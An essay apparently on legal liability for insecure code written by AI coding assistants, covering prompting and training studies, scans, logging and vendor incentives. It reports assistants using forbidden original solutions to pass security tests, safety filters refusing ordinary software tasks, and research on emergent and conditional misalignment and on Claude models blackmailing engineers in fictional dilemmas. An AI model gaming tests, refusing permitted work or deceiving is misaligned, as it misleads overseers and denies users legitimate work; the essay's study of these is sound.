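In the earlier example of 100,000 apps, a $5 million training programme prevents 400 breaches a year, so it pays for itself in the first year if the vendor expects to pay at least $12,500 per breach. Suppose each breach costs the victims $200,000, but only half are discovered. In a quarter of those, the victims can prove that the assistant wrote the flaw, and half of the resulting claims succeed in full. The vendor then pays for one breach in 16, an average of $12,500 per breach. If the victims could prove the assistant's role in only a fifth of the discovered breaches, the average would fall to $10,000, and the training would cost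 $1 million more than it saved in the first year. Legal fees would strengthen the incentive, because the vendor has to pay them even when it wins.

Courts also award damages slowly. The MOVEit cases had not reached trial three years after the breach, while leading vendors release new models several times a year. By the time a court ruled on the booking app, the vendor would probably have retired the model that built it. A vendor that expects to be liable may act in advance, but it will not learn quickly from court judgments which mistakes to fix.

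A vendor facing liability could spend money on lawyers, insurance or stronger indemnities from customers instead of on training its model to write secure code. If it rents the model from another company, it cannot retrain it. It can only change its own instructions, tools and templates, or pay the developer for a safer model.

Breaches may not fall in proportion to flaws, either. Suppose an app would have four exploitable flaws, and better training independently removes each with a probability of one half. Only one such app in 16 would have no flaws left, and an attacker needs only one flaw to break in. But attackers can search thousands of apps for the same mistake, so removing one common flaw, such as a database table that exposes patient records, could still prevent many breaches. Retraining a model doesn't fix apps that are already online, though a vendor that hosts them can scan and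 repair them.

### Asking for secure code

The easiest change is for the vendor to add a standing instruction to every request. In Wu and colleagues' test, one sentence about security nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working, secure solutions. Across the four models that received it, the sentence changed the share of working code by no more than 3.2 percentage points.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested a longer instruction on complete web applications. Andročec had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each build 100 applications twice, once from a plain description and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. With the paragraph, automated scanners reported about a third fewer problems per application, and the improvement was similar for both assistants. Serious findings in the code the assistants wrote themselves fell by nearly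 half. Three of the 200 applications with the paragraph failed to start, compared with five of the 200 without it. Scanner findings are not proven vulnerabilities, but Andročec used the same scanners on every application.

The paragraph had drawbacks. The assistants roughly doubled the number of outside software packages they relied on, often adding login software to applications that had no users to log in. Some of those packages had known vulnerabilities, so the number of serious package warnings rose. Claude Code's median building time rose from 180 to 350 seconds, and Codex's from 129 to 168. A vendor that pays for the computing power and competes on speed would notice the difference. The vendor could reduce the package problem by giving the assistant a list of vetted packages, since Andročec attributes the extra exposure to the choice of packages rather than to the security requirements.

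Older models seem to improve less when asked for secure code. *Broken by Default* (2026), which tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found that asking lowered the average share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. In *CodeAssay* (2026), a security prompt reduced one scanner's warnings about GPT-4o's code from 24 to 15, but low-severity warnings about Gemini 2.5 Flash's code rose from none to 20.

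The results also depend on whether researchers count programs that no longer work. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) gave a model detailed security requirements. Attacks failed against 86% of its working programs, up from 65% without any mention of security. But the number of programs that both worked and were secure rose only from 17 to 18 of 28. Those figures imply that about 21 programs worked when the model was given the requirements, compared with about 26 when it wasn't.

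Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they asked Claude Sonnet 4 to list the likely weaknesses before it started coding. The share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share that worked at all fell from 57% to 50%. Customers notice at once when software doesn't work, but may not discover for months that it is insecure. Without liability, a vendor would therefore have a commercial reason to prefer the less secure approach.

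### Changing the training

An instruction cannot supply knowledge that a model lacks, so the developer may also have to change how it trains the model. It can start with the training data, which is largely public code, including its mistakes. Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) warned in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* that insecure AI-written code could enter public collections and then the training data of later models. They added that developers may neglect security during training if the usual tests measure only whether code works.

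Training a model on more examples of secure code is not always enough. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training Qwen 3.5 35B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba. They trained one version only on examples of assistants writing secure code, and another on a mixture that included lessons on anticipating security risks and writing security tests.

The researchers then trained the second version further in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted each task eight times. An attempt scored 1 if the code worked and was secure, 0.5 if it only worked, and less than zero if it failed both sets of tests. The training made the model more likely to repeat what it had done in the higher-scoring attempts. In the other method, one copy of the model was given hints about the hidden vulnerability and corrected, word by word, the output of a copy without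 the hints.

The table shows the results on tasks that the researchers had kept out of the training.

| Training | Features in existing projects: works | Works and is secure | New web applications: works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 13.3% | 33.7% | 18.5% |
| Secure examples only | 62.0% | 9.3% | 48.1% | 27.9% |
| Mixed lessons | 62.0% | 12.7% | 47.7% | 32.2% |
| Mixed lessons, then reinforcement learning | 60.7% | 14.0% | 51.0% | 33.9% |
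| Mixed lessons, then hints | 60.0% | 15.3% | 46.8% | 32.9% |

For features in existing projects, even the best method gained only two points, little more than the variation between runs. The gains were much larger for new web applications, which are closer to what the booking firm asked for. In a separate test of web applications, reinforcement learning improved access control more than the hints did.

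Reinforcement learning works poorly on tasks that a model almost never gets right, because there are few successes to reward. This is discouraging for flaws such as information exposure, where nearly every attempt failed in Wu and colleagues' test. During training, about 30% of attempts at new applications earned the top score, compared with 15% of attempts at features in existing projects.

Security training did not make the model worse at ordinary programming. Its score on a general coding test rose from 60.9% to between 63.4% and 65%, depending on the method. The experiments used eight graphics processors and about 1,650 examples for the mixed lessons, both very small numbers for a leading AI company. Training a much larger model would cost more, but a developer that had not tried could not easily defend itself by saying that no methods were known.

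Good security tests are scarce, and training with bad ones rewards the wrong code. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that tests written by human programmers rejected 16.7% of secure solutions, mostly because the code differed from the original programmer's repair. The researchers' own system generates tests that attempt an attack and check whether it succeeds, and these rejected only 2.8%. They then trained a small Qwen model on solutions that had passed. Its share of working, secure solutions on SusVibes rose from 2.1% to 5.9%. Much of that gain came from the model writing more code that worked, since the share of its working solutions that were secure rose only from about 16% to 21%.

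A second AI model can also judge the code, without the need for tests. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used such a judge and improved a combined measure of security and working code by about 10%. Earlier training methods had often lowered that measure, by 14% to 54%. Since an empty program contains no vulnerabilities, the researchers had to penalise code much shorter than the original.

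### Scans, second opinions and templates

A vendor can also scan and repair a model's code without changing the model. When Surikov did this automatically with four Claude models, the differences between them shrank. Their first drafts averaged between 0.82 and 2.03 scanner findings per program, and their repaired versions averaged between 0.48 and 0.64. A vendor with a cheaper model could therefore close some of the gap by repairing its code. But Surikov used the same scanners to find flaws and to evaluate the repairs, so any flaw they could not detect would not have been counted.

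A second model might write secure code where the first did not. In Wu and colleagues' test of six models, the best single model solved 25.1% of the tasks securely, while 44% were solved securely by at least one model. Even choosing the best answer for each task would have left the other 56% without a secure solution. A vendor would also have to identify which answer was secure.

Ong and Vikati's experiment suggested that templates are more reliable for mistakes that have a standard solution. A vendor could start every new project with a closed database without training anything, so this is a likely response to liability.

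### A general disposition or a narrow habit?

Training would be much more useful if it gave a model a general concern for security, because no test can cover every app that customers might build. Within programming, some of the improvement carries over to new types of vulnerability. On 78 SusVibes tasks involving types absent from the SecureVibe training data, the original model solved 7.7% securely and the best trained version solved 19.2%. SecureVibe counted a type as new if its exact catalogue number was missing from the training data, so some of the new types may closely resemble familiar ones.

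Even the leading models are inconsistent at avoiding vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues built a small, a medium and a large task around each vulnerability, and the best model avoided the same vulnerability in all three only about 12% of the time. A model that implements an access rule correctly in one file may omit it when building the whole app.

Training on insecure code can change a model's behavior broadly. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts how Betley and colleagues trained models on code with vulnerabilities, and the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by giving malicious advice and acting deceptively. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), neither did models trained on insecure code that had an educational purpose. The apparent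 intention behind the code therefore seems to matter as well as the flaw.

Later experiments complicate the finding. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that the effect depended on a model's size and was larger in models that had behaved better beforehand. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists several replications, but also cites the objection that real developers don't train a model only on such narrow data.

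These results give developers a reason to remove deliberately harmful code from their training data, regardless of the law. They show that training on secure code did not cause the same harm, but not that it made models more careful in general.

Further training may also hide a problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. When its instructions resembled a coding task, however, it still gave a substantial number on two of eight questions, which a developer running only the standard test would have missed.

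Work at Anthropic suggests that explaining the reasons for good behaviour can help it carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts to stop older Claude models from doing things like blackmailing an engineer in fictional dilemmas. Training a model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on the test-like dilemmas did not improve the results of separate audits.

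Conversations in which Claude advised a person on an ethical problem worked better than the dilemmas, matching their best result with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better in an audit.

A developer might similarly show a model correct access rules and also teach it to ask who should be able to read each table and what an attacker could do with it. The planning lessons in SecureVibe, a modest step in that direction, produced more secure code than secure examples alone. But Kutasov and colleagues studied ethical dilemmas, so their results may not apply to programming. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic about such training. He writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in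 narrow contexts.

Liability might therefore lead vendors to train models in a growing number of specific secure coding habits before it leads to models that are generally disposed to write secure code. That would still help the patients, because the missing access rule is a common mistake that vendors can train models to avoid.

### How vendors might respond instead

A vendor might train its model to pass security tests without making its code much safer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues examined 5,174 attempts at SusVibes tasks in which the assistants could reach the internet and the project's history. In 16% of them, the assistant found and used the original solution, although its instructions forbade this. One model did so in 40% of its attempts. Damages for real breaches would be harder to game than a public test score, because attackers will try things that the test doesn't cover.

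Assistants might also refuse more requests. In Wu and colleagues' test, Anthropic's safety filters rejected some of Claude Fable 5's attempts, even though the tasks asked for ordinary software. A vendor worried about lawsuits might make its assistant refuse to write login pages or anything involving medical records, though lost sales would limit how far it went. For a user who cannot judge the risk, an occasional refusal may be better than an unsafe clinic app, especially if the assistant suggests an established booking service instead.

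Warnings cost vendors less than refusals or retraining. A vendor could have its assistant end every answer with a reminder to have an expert check the code, then blame anyone who did not. Most owners of small apps could not follow that advice. Courts could discourage such warnings by asking whether the user could have acted on them and whether a safer default would have cost little more. If a vendor's scan can detect that a table of patient records is open to the public, the vendor can usually restrict access to it.

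Vendors would pass some of this on to customers as higher prices and longer waits, even to customers whose apps carry little risk. But the training in the example costs only $50 per app, and a vendor could limit its slower checks to apps that store personal data.

Some vendors might withdraw from risky uses, as suppliers of implant materials did. Others could pretend to withdraw by banning medical apps in their terms while their assistants went on building them. The law should treat such a ban with suspicion, because a prompt about clinics and patients contains enough information for an assistant to refuse it, and the vendor could program the assistant to do so.

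Finally, customers might move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The model's developer may be abroad or earn nothing from the user, so a victim would have little chance of recovering damages from it. If these models wrote less secure code, the switch could defeat the purpose of liability. But customers who switched would lose the vendor's hosting and support, and would still be liable for their own apps. Researchers can also make open-weight models safer without a lawsuit by retraining them and publishing the method, as the SecureVibe team did.

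### Proving who wrote the faulty code

None of these incentives works well if nobody can show what the assistant did. Asking it to build the app again would prove little, because the same request can give different results. When Surikov ran each programming task ten times per model and method, only about four runs in five, on average, gave the most common result. The assistants also keep changing. Claude Code went through ten releases while Andročec was generating his applications.

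A useful log would record the version of the assistant and model, the vendor's standing instructions, the user's requests, the code the assistant proposed, and any warnings it gave. It would also show who made each later change. Neither side should be able to alter the log after a breach. Andročec's experiment used simple versions of the necessary tools. He kept a command log that allowed additions but no changes, and he took a digital fingerprint of the task descriptions before the assistants started, so any later edit could be detected.

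Such a log may not show why the assistant left out an access rule. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Not knowing why is a bigger problem for engineers who want to correct the mistake than for the patients, who have to prove what the assistant did and that it was defective.

The vendor usually holds the most complete records and could benefit from deleting them early. A legislature could require vendors to keep these records for several years, or let courts presume that the assistant wrote the disputed code if the vendor cannot produce them. But prompts may contain trade secrets or patient data, so a large store of logs would attract attackers. The vendor could reduce that risk by letting the deployer hold the full text and keeping only a cryptographic hash, which would show whether anyone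 had changed the text.

The hardest cases involve a user who seems to have rejected a secure suggestion. Suppose the assistant adds a rule that lets each patient read only her own records, which stops the clinic's receptionists from seeing the calendar. The owner of the booking firm types "make the calendar work again", and the assistant deletes the rule. The log would show her complaint followed by the deletion, but she had not chosen to expose the records. The assistant could have added a second rule for receptionists instead.

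If the assistant had explained that anyone on the internet could read the patients' records and the owner had told it to publish anyway, the firm should bear most of the cost. The patients made no such choice, so the log of that exchange should affect how the companies divide the damages rather than whether the patients receive them.

If every recorded refusal protected the vendor from liability, the vendor would have a reason to collect refusals. Its assistant could ask the user to approve dozens of security settings, described in technical language, until she started clicking "skip". A refusal should count only if the assistant described the specific danger in words the user could understand. For something as serious as an open medical database, the assistant could also keep the app private until she had dealt with the problem.

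### Incentives without liability

Coding assistants have been improving even though vendors face little liability for insecure code. The best score on SusVibes rose from 12.9% in Zhao and colleagues' 2025 tests to 37.4% in September 2026 on Endor Labs' extended version. Most of the gain came from writing more code that worked. The share of the top scorer's working solutions that were secure rose only from about 35% to 43%. The two tests are not identical, but the rise in the overall score is still large. Vendors are also paying for research on the problem. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, employed several of the SecureVibe researchers.

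However, competition improves function more than security. When Zhao and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the research tool SWE-agent, the newer model produced working code more than twice as often. On tasks that both models could solve, its code was secure 1.3 times as often. With two other assistants, its working code was less secure than the older model's. Vendors compete harder on function because customers can see whether an app works.

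Bad publicity may put some pressure on vendors, but insecure code is only one of several complaints about coding assistants. In *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants*, Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues (2026) collected 14,253 comments about GitHub Copilot from three online forums and identified 383 that raised concerns about security, privacy or trust. Their search probably missed some. Insecure suggestions were one of four main themes, alongside data exposure, copyright and overreliance on AI. The comments end in March 2025, before many people without programming experience began publishing whole apps.

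Large business customers have more influence. They can ask for test results, insist on an outside audit or move thousands of programmers to another assistant. Lovable's and Cursor's certificates suggest that vendors think these buyers care about security. Small customers also benefit if the vendor improves the model that everyone uses, but not if it sells a better security scan only to large companies.

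Liability would give vendors the most added incentive to train for secure code where buyers have little reason to ask about security. A hospital that buys an assistant for its own programmers will be blamed if patient records leak, so it is likely to ask how the assistant handles access rules. But the owner of the booking firm may choose a cheap plan because it builds the calendar fastest.
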